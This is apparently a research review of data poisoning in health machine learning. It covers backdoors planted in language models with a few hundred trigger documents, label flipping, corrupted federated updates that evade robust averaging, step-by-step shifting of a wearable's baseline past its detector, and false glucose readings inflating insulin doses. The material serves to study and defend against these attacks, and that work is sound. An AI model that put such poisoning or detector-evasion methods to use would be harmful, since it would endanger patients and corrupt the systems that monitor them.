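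The best evidence that dataset size doesn't matter comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. A hundred such documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When they fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

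This makes sense for a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them makes the poisoned documents rarer without training the model to respond differently to the phrase. In a separate experiment, however, Souly and colleagues found that a long period of further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

Flipped labels are different because clean data contradicts them. UCI HAR has 7,352 training samples, according to Chathoth and Lee, so the 5% of flipped labels that damaged Shahid and colleagues' models came to at most about 370, which is within Abtahi and colleagues' range. In a dataset a hundred times larger, 370 flipped labels would be 0.05% of the total, and correctly labelled samples of the same activities would heavily outnumber them. Even flipping 1% of labels did little harm in the original experiment, so there is no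 reason to expect 370 to damage a model trained on the larger dataset.

A sensor backdoor may fall somewhere between these cases. An attacker targeting a language model can invent a phrase that nobody would write, but real people's movements are varied and noisy, so something like the trigger may turn up by chance in clean recordings and weaken what the model learns about the trigger. Only an experiment that adds clean recordings while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed could settle this. The experiments in Abtahi and colleagues' summary table covered language models, image models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, but none used data from wearables. Most ran on standard laboratory benchmarks, and only some involved medical images.

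Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical healthcare scenarios but carried out no attacks. The scenarios include a poisoned radiology system, a biased organ-transplant system and a corrupted model that a supplier sells to many hospitals. In the most elaborate, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics over 12 to 18 months with scripted symptoms, and a hospital later trains its models on the records. They rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. They also relied on judgement rather than measurement to estimate that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack.

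The analysis is a good argument against relying on a large dataset for protection. For wearables, however, the figure of 100 to 500 is extrapolated from other kinds of model.

### Corrupt updates in federated learning

In federated learning, a dishonest user can falsify either the readings on their own phone or the update that the phone sends to the server. The server usually combines the updates by taking a weighted average:

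new model = Σ (nₖ / n) · Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the set of model values from phone k, nₖ is the number of samples that phone used, and n is the total across all phones. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to corrupt Wₖ after honest training, such as reversing the sign of every value and increasing its magnitude. A phone that overstated nₖ would also gain extra influence.

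Backdoors can also spread this way. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of federated models for medical images, found that under plain averaging the trigger worked up to 99.93% of the time on one dataset and 100% on another. FedPer, another way of combining the updates, reduced the trigger's success rate to zero on a third dataset but remained highly vulnerable on one of the others. These results come from images, and motion or heart data could behave differently.

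A simplified example with invented figures shows why plain averaging is fragile. Five phones each send a change to one number in the model. Four send genuine changes of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The fifth sends a false change of −9.9. The average of all five is then −1.1, so one phone has turned the combined change into one of the same size in the opposite direction.

Robust averaging replaces the plain average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum chooses the update closest to its neighbours. With five phones and one suspected attacker, it scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the two nearest others. The update of 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while −9.9 scores more than 230.

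| Rule | Calculation | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.5 − 9.9) / 5 | −1.1 |
| Median | Middle of −9.9, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 | 0.97 |
| Krum | Update with the lowest distance score | 1.0 |

All three robust rules give nearly the right answer. The median stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the fifth phone sends, because the honest phones set those limits. But if the attacker controls three of the five phones and sends −9.9 from each, the median is −9.9. Raza and colleagues note that such methods generally work only if attackers make up less than half of the participants or the number of attackers is known in advance. A hospital network can probably meet that requirement because it knows its members, but a free app may not, because anyone can install it on any number of phones.

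Attackers can also avoid extreme values by keeping their false updates within the range of honest ones, as in research cited by Abtahi and colleagues. In the example, this would shift the median by less than 0.1. But a real model has thousands or millions of values and trains over many rounds, so small shifts in a consistent direction can add up.

### Finding and repairing poisoned data

Raza and colleagues tried to identify bad updates before averaging. Their server trains a reference model on a public dataset that it trusts, and records how the model responds internally to each input. It then trains a one-class detector on these records. This kind of detector learns only from normal examples and flags anything that looks different. When a phone sends an update, the server loads it into the reference model, runs the public test data through it and calculates h, the percentage of responses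 that the detector flags. It discards the update if h is higher than

P = h_test + |h_test − h_train|

where h_train and h_test are the percentages that the detector flags for the trusted model itself, on its training and test data.

They tested the detector on two tasks, recognising 14 everyday activities and classifying heartbeats in electrocardiograms from 47 people. Each test simulated two honest devices and one attacker, who used four ways of poisoning data and four ways of corrupting the model directly. For activities, the cut-off was 30, and the attacker scored 81 to 100 while the honest devices scored 10 to 23.5. For heartbeats, the cut-off was 25, and the attacker scored 47.7 to 100 while the honest devices scored 9.7 to 22.1. The server therefore rejected all of the attacker's updates and accepted all of the honest ones.

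These attacks were fairly crude. The attacker's lowest score, 47.7, came from swapping the labels of only two of the five kinds of heartbeat, which suggests that a subtler attack could score below the cut-off. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that many attackers could each contribute a little poisoned data without being detected and together do real damage. They also assumed that an attacker might know exactly how the detector works, but tested only attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The method also depends on nobody poisoning the public dataset.

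A developer who can see the data itself can repair poisoned labels. Shahid and colleagues set aside a small trusted set of samples with labels they knew were correct. For each suspect sample, they found the nine most similar trusted samples and replaced its label with the most common label among them. With 30% of labels flipped, this raised the neural network's accuracy from 19% to 89% and the random forest's from 27% to 88%. The trusted samples came from the same 30 volunteers as the rest of the data, which made the repair easier than it would be with data from strangers' phones.

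Trusted data is expensive to collect and goes out of date, so *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* instead used language models to find and correct false labels. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini short stretches of motion data from three public datasets, each with a false activity label, and asked whether the label was wrong and what it should be. Without any examples, GPT-4 detected 97% to 100% of the false labels and correctly repaired 83% to 97% of those it detected. After seeing three examples of each activity, all three models scored 100% on both tasks.

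The detection scores are weak evidence that the models can spot false labels, because every label in the test was false. A program that answered "wrong" every time would also have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 came close to doing that on one dataset, where it flagged 97% of the labels but found the right replacement for only 13% of those. The repair scores are better evidence, since a model can't get them by always giving the same answer. Newer language models would probably repair labels better, but a developer would also need to know how many correct labels they would change, which this experiment did not measure. The researchers also point out that sending people's motion data to an outside company creates a privacy risk.

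Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing several models instead. A hospital would run models from different suppliers alongside older versions of its own, and staff would investigate if one began to disagree with the others about a particular group of patients. Someone who poisoned one supplier's data would probably not have poisoned the rest. But a new version may disagree with an old one because it is better. Abtahi and colleagues also say that nobody has yet validated the idea or worked out its cost.

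### Why unusual patients look like attackers

All of these filters rely on honest data being similar to other honest data. In the averaging example, suppose that the fifth phone belonged to an honest person with a rare heart rhythm, and that −9.9 was the change the model needed to recognise that rhythm. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum would give the same results as before, because they use only the numbers, which would be identical.

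*Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, a survey of attacks and defences, warns that natural differences between users' data can resemble manipulation, which attackers can exploit. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* describes CollaPois, an attack that uses the natural variety among users to hide a corrupted model shared by compromised devices.

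In Raza and colleagues' heartbeat results, one honest device scored 22.1, close to the cut-off of 25. The honest devices' data was only mildly unusual, with 40% to 50% fewer examples of one type of heartbeat than other devices had. A patient whose heart produces a rhythm that hardly appears in the public dataset could easily score higher. Raza and colleagues list rare diseases among the cases their method doesn't suit.

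Repairing labels can do similar harm. The UCI HAR volunteers were all under 50. If an 80-year-old who walks slowly with a frame correctly labels a recording as walking, the nine most similar trusted samples may well be of younger people standing. The filter would then replace the true label with a false one, and the model would train on the false label.

Attackers are also likely to be rare, so a filter will probably exclude more honest people than attackers. Suppose an app has 10,000 contributors, ten of them attackers, and its filter catches 95% of attackers and wrongly rejects 3% of honest people. It would exclude nine or ten attackers and about 300 honest contributors, so roughly 97% of the people it excluded would be honest. Disproportionately many of these honest people would have unusual bodies or illnesses, and without their data the model would become less accurate for people like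 them.

A developer can raise the cut-off to keep these patients' updates, but that also lets in more poisoned ones. To tell the two apart, the server would need other evidence, such as a clinic's record that the patient has the unusual rhythm, but federated learning is designed to keep such information off the server.

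## Poisoning a model that adapts to one person

Robust averaging protects a shared model by comparing users' contributions, which limits what a dishonest minority can do. A model that adapts to one person has only one contributor, so there is no honest majority to counter malware on that person's phone. If the malware controls the phone's health data, it may control every reading the model learns from.

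A device that adapts to one person can compare each new reading with that person's past readings. Suppose a watch averages its wearer's resting pulse over 30 nights, and the average is 60 beats a minute. If a false reading of 300 replaced a reading of 60, the average would rise by (300 − 60) / 30 = 8 beats. A watch that rejects any reading more than 8 beats from the average would block this. But an attacker could still raise the average by 8 beats with a series of smaller false readings, each close enough to the current average for the watch to accept it.

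### How fast a baseline can move

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly an attack of this kind works. They had computer networks in mind, where a detector learns what normal traffic looks like, but the same method applies to a single number such as a pulse. The detector stores the average c of n past readings and accepts a new reading x if

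|x − c| ≤ r

where r is the tolerance. It then uses x to update c. The attacker wants to move c until the detector accepts a value that it would once have flagged, such as a feverish wearer's pulse of 75.

The most effective false reading is always c + r, the highest value the detector's tolerance allows, because any lower reading would move the average less. How far the average moves then depends on whether the detector discards old readings.

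If it keeps everything, its memory grows. The first false reading makes the average cover n + 1 readings and moves it by r / (n + 1), the second moves it by r / (n + 2), and so on. After i false readings, the total shift is

r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ r · ln(1 + i/n)

The fractions can be drawn as bars that fit under the curve 1/x between n and n + i, and the area under that curve is the logarithm. Each false reading therefore counts for less than the one before. Kloft and Laskov credit Nelson and Joseph with finding in 2006 that the attacker's work grows exponentially with the distance.

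If the detector has a fixed window, n stays the same, and something has to leave whenever a new reading arrives. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the detector removes a value equal to the current average, so the update is c + (x − c)/n. With x at c + r, every false reading moves the average by r/n, and the total shift after i of them is

r · i/n

The last false reading now shifts the average as much as the first. With the watch's window of 30 nights and tolerance of 8 beats, malware in full control would report 68 on the first night and raise the average to about 60.3. On the second night it could report 68.3. The table shows how long it would take to raise the average further.

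| Rise in the baseline | Fixed window of 30 nights | Growing memory, starting with 30 nights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 beats | 30 nights | At least 52 nights |
| 16 beats | 60 nights | At least 192 nights |
| 24 beats | 90 nights | At least 573 nights |

Once the baseline reaches 68, the watch accepts anything up to 76, so a feverish pulse of 75 no longer raises an alarm.

A real 30-night window would drop the oldest reading instead of an average one. Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent, but in the pulse example dropping the oldest reading makes the attack faster, because the window discards old readings of 60 while the average is already above 60. The baseline passes 68 on night 22 and reaches about 73 by night 30.

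They also tried dropping whichever stored reading was most similar to the new one, hoping to keep the memory varied. In simulations, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of false readings. It grew slowly when each reading had only a few numbers, but faster than with the simple fixed window when each had many. The rule might therefore be useful for a pulse, which is a single number, although the simulations tested no fewer than two numbers per reading.

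### When some of the readings are true

The attacker's position is much weaker if true readings keep arriving. Let v be the fraction of readings that the attacker supplies, and suppose that the baseline is already s beats too high. A false reading raises it by r/n. A true reading averages 60, so it pulls the baseline down by s/n. The expected change per night is

[v · r − (1 − v) · s] / n

This is zero when s = r · v/(1 − v), and the shift levels off there. An attacker who falsifies 10% of the nights can expect to move the baseline by only 8 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.9 beats, however long the attack lasts. After 30 nights the expected shift is about 0.5 beats. A source of true readings that the attacker can't reach therefore protects the wearer better than a longer memory, which only delays the attack. If malware supplies every reading, v = 1 and the formula sets no limit on the shift.

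These results assume that the attacker knows the detector's rule and its current average, and can add readings but not change old ones. Malware that could rewrite the stored history would not need to move the average step by step. The levelling-off result also assumes that the true readings are independent of one another, lie within r of the original average and centre on it, and that the detector accepts all of them however far the baseline has moved. A resting pulse doesn't behave like this, because a cold or a hard week of training can shift it for days. The 0.9 beats is only an average, and a few nights of false readings close together could briefly push a 30-night baseline further.

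Kloft and Laskov then dropped the assumption that the detector accepts every true reading. Their second detector measures what fraction of true readings it refuses. If that fraction exceeds a limit α, it restores an earlier, safe average and stops learning for a while. The expected shift then stays below

r · [v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

With v at 10% and α at 5%, this comes to about 1.4 beats. α is difficult to measure on a watch. A busy web server receives enough requests to estimate it within a day. A watch that records one resting pulse a night would reject one or two readings a month at a rate of 5% and three at 10%, so it would need many months to tell the two rates apart. It would also reject more readings if its wearer fell ill.

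All of the paper's tests on real data used network traffic, not health data. Kloft and Laskov took 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a research institute and 69 malicious ones. An attacker with full control succeeded after sending false requests equal to at most 35% of the 250 in the detector's memory. They also calculated that an attacker with partial control would need between about 5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. For one type, they calculated a threshold of 15.2%, which matched simulations in which an attacker with 16% of the traffic succeeded and one with 14% failed. Such small shares were enough because the malicious requests were already close to the tolerance, outside it by no more than 0.18 of r, which would be 1.4 beats on the watch.

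### Neural networks that adapt in use

A neural network can also adapt during use, adjusting itself to each new input without being given the correct answer. This is called test-time adaptation. It helps when the inputs no longer resemble the training data, as when a model trained on images from clear weather receives images taken in fog. It also lets anyone who can send an input influence the model.

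In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) attacked four methods of adapting image classifiers. Their attacker could send images but could not see the model's internal values or outputs. One method, DUA, keeps running averages of the signals inside the network and moves them towards each new input, much as a watch updates a baseline. Ten images with added random noise cut the accuracy of one model using DUA from 76.20% to 41.83%. Because random noise was enough, a failing sensor might do similar damage.

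A second method, test-time training, gives the network a side task. The network rotates each incoming image, predicts the angle, and is updated to reduce its error, which usually improves its performance on the main task as well. Cong and colleagues found that 5,000 ordinary images raised such a model's accuracy on blurred pictures by 8.5 percentage points, and that 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points. A third method lost between 2.9 and 11.6 points of accuracy, depending on the type of picture, even when each batch of images had only a one-in-five chance of being poisoned.

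Three of the four defences tested failed to stop the attack: reducing the number of colours, compressing the images and randomly resizing them. The fourth, training the network in advance on poisoned examples, stopped the attack but made the network less accurate, and each round of training took about 13 times as long.

*Lethean Attack* (Perry, 2020) made a network with test-time training forget what it had learned. The attack used pictures from the training set, turned on their side or upside down, so that the side task trained the network incorrectly. After 1,000 pictures, accuracy fell from 90.2% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories. A few dozen pictures were enough to do serious damage. Images made of random pixels had no effect on this network, so noise that ruins one adaptive model may be harmless to another.

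A developer who watches for falling accuracy may notice an attack too late. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) poisoned an image model over 1,000 updates while keeping its accuracy close to normal, at 82.09%. One more update, on unaltered data, reduced its accuracy to 27.66%. Their attacker could see the model's internal values. Malware on a phone could do this only if the model ran on the phone and the malware had access to it.

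Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, explain mathematically why a model can seem to withstand an attack and then suddenly fail. In their analysis, a "teacher" supplies correct labels, a "student" model learns from them one batch at a time, and an attacker alters the labels in between. The distance d is 0 if the student gives the teacher's answers and 1 if it gives the attacker's. Larger alterations cost the attacker more, and C sets the price, so a high C means a weak attack. For a simple linear model that learns from very large batches, the student settles at

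d = 1/(1 + C)

If the attacker wants the opposite of every correct answer, the student still gets everything right while d is below one half, but gets everything wrong just above it. Accuracy therefore drops from 100% to zero when C falls below 1, without declining first.

Small batches make the student easier to mislead. With P examples in each batch, an attacker who looks only one step ahead achieves an average d of 1/(1 + C · P/(P + 2)). At C = 2, that is 0.375 for batches of ten but 0.6 for single examples, which is past the tipping point. When examples arrive one at a time, the attacker can tailor each alteration to the example. A personal health model may well learn from a few readings at a time, so its designers have reason for concern. Margiotta and colleagues also found that an attacker who can alter only a tenth of each large batch faces ten times the cost, which agrees with Kloft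 and Laskov's finding that a source of true data is a strong protection.

Their experiments on pictures of handwritten digits, cats and dogs showed the same sudden collapse in four kinds of network, though it was less abrupt than in the formula. The attacker altered only labels. Malware that can falsify glucose readings can also falsify the labels of a model that predicts glucose an hour ahead, because the model learns by comparing its prediction with the reading an hour later, and that reading is the label.

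None of these four studies used data from wearables. Pulse and glucose change more slowly than a stream of unrelated photographs, and a device can reject values that no living person could have. The accuracy figures therefore can't be used to predict how a health model would perform, but they show that, in a network that keeps learning, a small amount of bad data can undo what the network learned from a large amount of good data.

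### After the false readings stop

Suppose the malware disappears when the watch's baseline has just reached 68, and the wearer's true pulse is still 60. With the simple fixed window, each true reading closes a thirtieth of the remaining gap, so the error halves in about 21 nights. A window that drops the oldest reading recovers completely after 30. A growing memory is harder to poison but takes longer to recover. After 52 nights of poisoning it contains 82 readings, so it needs another 82 true ones to halve the error.

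If the attack goes slightly further, the baseline may never recover. At a baseline of 68, a true reading of 60 is at the edge of the tolerance. One more false night raises the fixed-window baseline to about 68.3, which puts a reading of 60 outside the tolerance. The watch then flags its wearer's healthy pulse as abnormal and excludes it from the baseline, which stays wrong. A real pulse varies, though, and an occasional 61 or 62 would start to bring the baseline back down. If the attacker had pushed the baseline to 80, even those readings would be excluded. Kloft and Laskov's second detector would recover by restoring an earlier average, provided that it had saved one from before the attack.

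The image models recovered, but not immediately. Cong and colleagues gave a DUA model 500 clean images after poisoning it, and its accuracy on blurred pictures returned to about 66%, whether they had used 50 poisoned images or 500. When the 500 clean images came before the 500 poisoned ones, accuracy ended at 44%. The most recent images affected accuracy most. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks did no permanent damage, but point out that a temporary loss of accuracy is enough to cause an accident.

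### How Omnipod 5 learns a basal rate

Omnipod 5 is a commercial insulin system whose makers have published enough about how it adapts to trace what false readings might do. Its pump, the Pod, sticks to the skin, and the user replaces it at least every three days. Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues (2021), in *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, report that the Pod receives a glucose reading every five minutes and gives a tiny dose of insulin to bring glucose towards the user's target. Adolfsson, Hanas and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, add that the Pod predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead and uses the prediction to raise, lower or pause delivery.

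These adjustments start from a basal rate, the steady background supply of insulin a person needs between meals. Each time the user changes the Pod, the system recalculates this rate from the amount of insulin they have been receiving, not directly from their glucose. Adolfsson and colleagues describe a fading average of total daily insulin that gives most weight to the previous four or five Pods, which would cover roughly two weeks. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* (Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a fading memory of six days. According to Forlenza and colleagues, the rate generally settles after two or three Pod changes, or six to nine days.

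The published design suggests that falsely high glucose readings could raise later insulin doses. The Pod would respond to the readings by giving more insulin, and the user might see them and take an extra correction dose, which also counts towards the daily total. At the next Pod change, the system would treat the higher total as a sign that the user needs more insulin and would set a higher basal rate. The new Pod would start from that rate even if the readings were accurate again. This is an inference from descriptions of the algorithm, not an experimental result.

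An example with invented figures shows roughly how long the effect might last. The algorithm is proprietary, so suppose it weights the latest four Pods at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The user needs 40 units of insulin a day, but false readings while one Pod is in use raise delivery to 50. Delivery then returns to 40 because the readings are true again.

| Pod | Insulin delivered per day | Estimate for the next Pod |
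|---|---|---|
| With false readings | 50 units | 44 units |
| First with true readings | 40 units | 43 units |
| Second | 40 units | 42 units |
| Third | 40 units | 41 units |
| Fourth | 40 units | 40 units |

Three days of false readings would affect the starting rate for the next 12 days. If the false readings lasted for four Pods, the estimate would reach 50.

One of the system's limits is a multiple of a learned value, so it gives less protection if that value is wrong. Adolfsson and colleagues report that Omnipod 5 can deliver up to four times the adaptive basal rate when glucose is high. If half of the user's daily insulin is basal, an estimated daily total of 40 units gives a basal rate of 0.83 units an hour and a ceiling of 3.3. An estimate of 44 units raises the ceiling to 3.7.

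Other features make such an attack difficult. The Pod receives glucose readings directly from the sensor on the user's body, so malware on the phone can't alter them. False readings could still come from the sensor or its radio link. The algorithm is also more conservative during a new user's first Pod, when it has little data about them. Once the readings are accurate again, it can reduce or pause insulin within minutes, which would offset much of an excessive basal rate. An attack strong enough to raise the estimate quickly would probably cause an insulin overdose that the user would notice at the time.

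The adaptation doesn't change the settings the bolus calculator uses for meals and corrections. Users set those themselves, with advice from their clinicians, so false readings can't change them automatically. But a clinician who looked at two weeks of falsely high glucose might well recommend settings that give larger doses. As with Trio, a setting changed by hand would stay in place until someone changed it again.

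Forlenza and colleagues tested Omnipod 5 at home with 36 people for two weeks and saw no severe hypoglycaemia. Earlier studies of the algorithm included missed and excessive mealtime insulin doses, fatty meals and exercise. All of these change a person's true glucose, so the studies tested how the system responds to an unusual day but did not test how it responds to a sensor that is wrong for several days. These descriptions date from 2021 and 2024, and the manufacturer may have changed the algorithm since.

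Other insulin systems learn over different periods. Adolfsson and colleagues report that the MiniMed 780G estimates daily dose and insulin sensitivity from the insulin delivered every 24 hours. CamAPS FX, a control app, learns from earlier insulin delivery and meal doses and adapts to patterns within the day, from day to day and after meals. Both could in principle learn from extra insulin delivered because of false readings.

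### The cost of adapting slowly

A designer could make all of these attacks harder by slowing the adaptation or turning it off, but the model would then be less able to keep up with changes in the patient. Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, examined a fixed model that predicts whether a person with type 1 diabetes will have low glucose within the next hour. They built it with about six months of sensor data from each of 225 adults. The model missed more lows during periods when a patient's glucose ran high, and gave more false alarms during periods when glucose ran low. They conclude that developers must keep monitoring such models and retrain them when necessary.

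In the watch example, slower adaptation would also make the watch slower to learn genuine changes in the wearer's pulse. Suppose the wearer's true pulse rises by 6 beats and stays there, perhaps because of a new medicine. The table shows how long malware in full control would need to raise the baseline by 8 beats, and how much of the genuine change the watch would learn in a month.

| Memory | False nights needed for a rise of 8 beats | Genuine 6-beat rise learned after 30 nights |
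|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of 7 nights | 7 | 5.9 beats |
| Fixed window of 30 nights | 30 | 3.8 beats |
| Fixed window of 90 nights | 90 | 1.7 beats |
| Growing memory, starting with 365 nights | At least 628 | 0.5 beats |

The growing memory would delay the attacker for well over a year, but a month after a real change in the wearer's pulse, it would still compare new readings with the old pulse. A narrower tolerance has a similar drawback, because it blocks sudden changes whether they are real or false, and many real medical changes are sudden. If a heart medicine lowered the wearer's pulse from 60 to 50 within a few days, a watch with a tolerance of 8 beats would reject the new readings, perhaps permanently. An attacker who moved the baseline by a fraction of a beat each night would still get through.

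Perry recognised the same problem in neural networks. The paper suggests allowing only updates that agree to some extent with what the network has already learned, which could prevent an attacker from making it forget. It adds that such a network would struggle to adapt to an abrupt change, so the method suits data that changes smoothly.

A device also cannot solve the problem by learning only when its data look normal. After correcting for the amount of data, Leung and colleagues found that the model's inputs differed most from its training data when patients' glucose was highly variable, yet the model caught more of the low-glucose episodes in those periods. A rule that treated the change in inputs as a fault would have been wrong, because the change had not made the model less safe.

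Insulin systems can't use a very long memory, because an infection or a stomach upset can change a person's insulin needs within hours. They partly avoid the trade-off by handling short-term changes separately from what they learn. Omnipod 5 adjusts insulin delivery every five minutes but updates its basal rate only when the Pod is changed. CamAPS FX has a Boost mode that increases insulin by about 35% when glucose is high, and Moser and colleagues note that periods in this mode contribute less to what the algorithm learns. A user with a fever can therefore get more insulin immediately without greatly altering the system's long-term estimate. But the estimate has to adapt when a child reaches puberty and needs more insulin for years, and an attacker who raised an adult's glucose readings slowly enough could produce a similar pattern.

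## When a device doses or stimulates on false readings

An insulin system such as Omnipod 5 responds to a false glucose reading within minutes, so a user could receive an overdose before the reading had much effect on what the system learns. The glucose-app experiment by Elnawawy and colleagues and the test rig built by Bird and colleagues both concern this immediate danger.

### How a glucose reading becomes a dose

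An automated insulin system repeats a short calculation every few minutes. A simplified version is

dose = (G − T) / S − I

where G is the latest glucose reading, T is the user's target, and S is how far one unit of insulin lowers their glucose. I is the insulin on board, meaning insulin that the pump has already given but that hasn't finished working. Real controllers also predict where glucose is heading and allow for carbohydrates, which the user usually has to enter at mealtimes.

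A hypothetical user has a target of 110 mg/dL, a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin and 1 unit still on board. At a true reading of 180, the pump gives (180 − 110) / 50 − 1 = 0.4 units. If it receives a false reading of 250 instead, it gives 1.8 units. The user then has 2.8 units on board, enough to lower their true glucose from 180 to 40, which is dangerously low.

Subtracting I stops the pump from repeating the same correction every five minutes. At the next false reading of 250, the calculation gives 140 / 50 − 2.8 = 0. But if the reading stays at 250 while the body uses up the insulin, I falls and the pump gives more.

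Suppose instead that the readings become accurate again while the user's glucose is still 180. The calculation then gives −1.4 units, but a pump can't remove insulin from the body. It can only pause the background (basal) supply. For a user with a basal rate of 0.83 units an hour, withholding 1.4 units would take about an hour and 40 minutes. Rapid-acting insulin works most strongly an hour or two after it enters the body and continues for several hours, so much of the excess would already have taken effect by then.

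The brain depends on glucose. Giansanti (2021), in *Cybersecurity and the Digital-Health*, explains that the body first responds to low glucose by releasing glucagon and epinephrine, hormones that raise it. If glucose stays low, thinking and movement suffer, and the person can die. Eating sugar or injecting glucagon raises glucose but doesn't remove the insulin, so glucose may fall again. Someone who is asleep or already confused may not be able to treat themselves.

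When a glucose reading is falsely low, the pump gives less insulin or none, and glucose rises. Without enough insulin, the body can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also kill.

### A real sensor and a simulated patient

Because it would be unethical to give a person too much insulin to see what an attack does, Bird and colleagues built a test rig that connects a real glucose sensor to a simulated patient. A computer model of a person with type 1 diabetes calculates their glucose once a minute. Two small pumps mix a glucose solution with a salt solution to match that value and push the mixture past a commercial continuous glucose monitor. The monitor sends its reading through a phone to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller, which suggests a dose. The computer model then uses that dose to calculate how the patient's true glucose responds.

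For the attack, the researchers used a phone app that replaced the sensor's readings with higher ones during a set period. They measured the sensor's error as the mean absolute relative difference, or MARD:

MARD = average of |reading − true glucose| / true glucose

The mean absolute relative difference (MARD) was 3.6% over three normal runs and 18.8% over three runs with the attack. During the attack, the controller suggested more insulin than in the normal runs, with a spike about 100 minutes into the simulation.

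Sensors of this kind usually shut down if their readings are abnormal or change too quickly. This one kept working, even when the attack sometimes lapsed and the reported glucose dropped abruptly to its true value before rising again. Bird and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

An average error of 18.8% is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. If every reading were 18.8% too high, a controller aiming for 110 mg/dL would hold the user's true glucose at about 93, which is normal. But if four-fifths of the readings were correct and the rest were 94% too high, the average error would be the same, and a true glucose of 120 would appear as 233 during the attack. With the invented user's sensitivity of 50, that would add about 2.3 units to the dose. MARD also treats high and low errors alike, although they cause opposite dosing mistakes. Bird and colleagues cite 20% as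 a clinical limit for a sensor's MARD, so the sensor would have passed a test based on MARD alone even while under attack.

All of the runs used the same virtual adult eating the same 60-gram carbohydrate meal. Their close agreement shows that the rig gives repeatable results, but not how the attack would affect a child, someone who had just exercised or someone with a different sensitivity to insulin. Bird and colleagues had checked the computer model on 30 virtual people with three meals each, but they did not repeat the attack on all of them.

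A simulated patient also can't feel shaky and eat something, check a suspicious reading with a fingerstick, or sleep through an alarm. The rig simulated the insulin pump too, so the experiment could not show whether a real pump's limits would have reduced the overdose. Bird and colleagues plot the additional insulin but don't total it, and they say a life-threatening overdose could follow if nobody noticed the attack. Their experiment is good evidence that false readings can pass through a commercial sensor and increase the suggested dose, but much weaker evidence about how often patients would be harmed.

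The researchers tuned OpenAPS to each virtual patient beforehand, and it calculated doses with fixed equations, so the attack could not poison it. Testing for poisoning would require a controller that adapts and several simulated days. The researchers would have to stop the attack, wait for the extra insulin to wear off, and compare the doses with those from a run without false readings.

### How altered readings mislead a prediction

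Elnawawy and colleagues tested the part of a diabetes app that predicts glucose, rather than a sensor and a dosing controller. They used a published neural network designed for sequences of measurements, and data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each person had worn a glucose monitor for eight weeks, which gave about 10,000 readings for training and 2,500 for testing. They tested a personal model for each patient and a shared model trained on all six.

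They measured accuracy with the root mean square error, which squares each error before averaging, so large mistakes count for more. According to the network's developers, its average error was 18.2 mg/dL for predictions 30 minutes ahead and 31.7 mg/dL for predictions 60 minutes ahead. Before the attack, the seven models tested had an average error of about 18.3 mg/dL, and the worst had about 21 mg/dL.

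The simulated attacker could change only the glucose monitor's readings. They could see the patient's insulin doses and meals, but they did not know how the model worked and did not have its training data. Software searched for false readings that would push the prediction into the high range, which the researchers defined as above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and above 180 mg/dL after a meal. The false readings also had to be above these limits, and they could not exceed 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the dataset.

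The attack made the models' predictions less accurate with either limit. The table shows how often the models predicted high glucose when the patient's true glucose was normal or low.

| True glucose | Limit for "high" | Least affected patient | Most affected patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 mg/dL | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | 180 mg/dL | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | 125 mg/dL | 72.4% | 100% |
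| Low | 180 mg/dL | 28.0% | 100% |

These percentages don't show that machine learning is unusually easy to fool. Every false reading was already above the limit, so a program that simply repeated the latest reading would have been wrong every time. The neural network did better than such a program for some patients, perhaps because it also used their meals, insulin doses and earlier readings. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients' richer histories made their models more robust, but they did not test this.

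The experiment also did not calculate a dose from the predicted glucose. With the invented user's settings and no insulin on board, a prediction of 126 would lead to a dose of about 0.3 units, and a prediction of 180 would lead to 1.4. If the person's true glucose were 65, those 1.4 units could lower it by another 70. Both predictions would count as successful attacks under the 125 limit, although the second is far more dangerous. The most worrying results are therefore those for low glucose and the 180 limit, which ranged from 28% to 100% depending on the patient.

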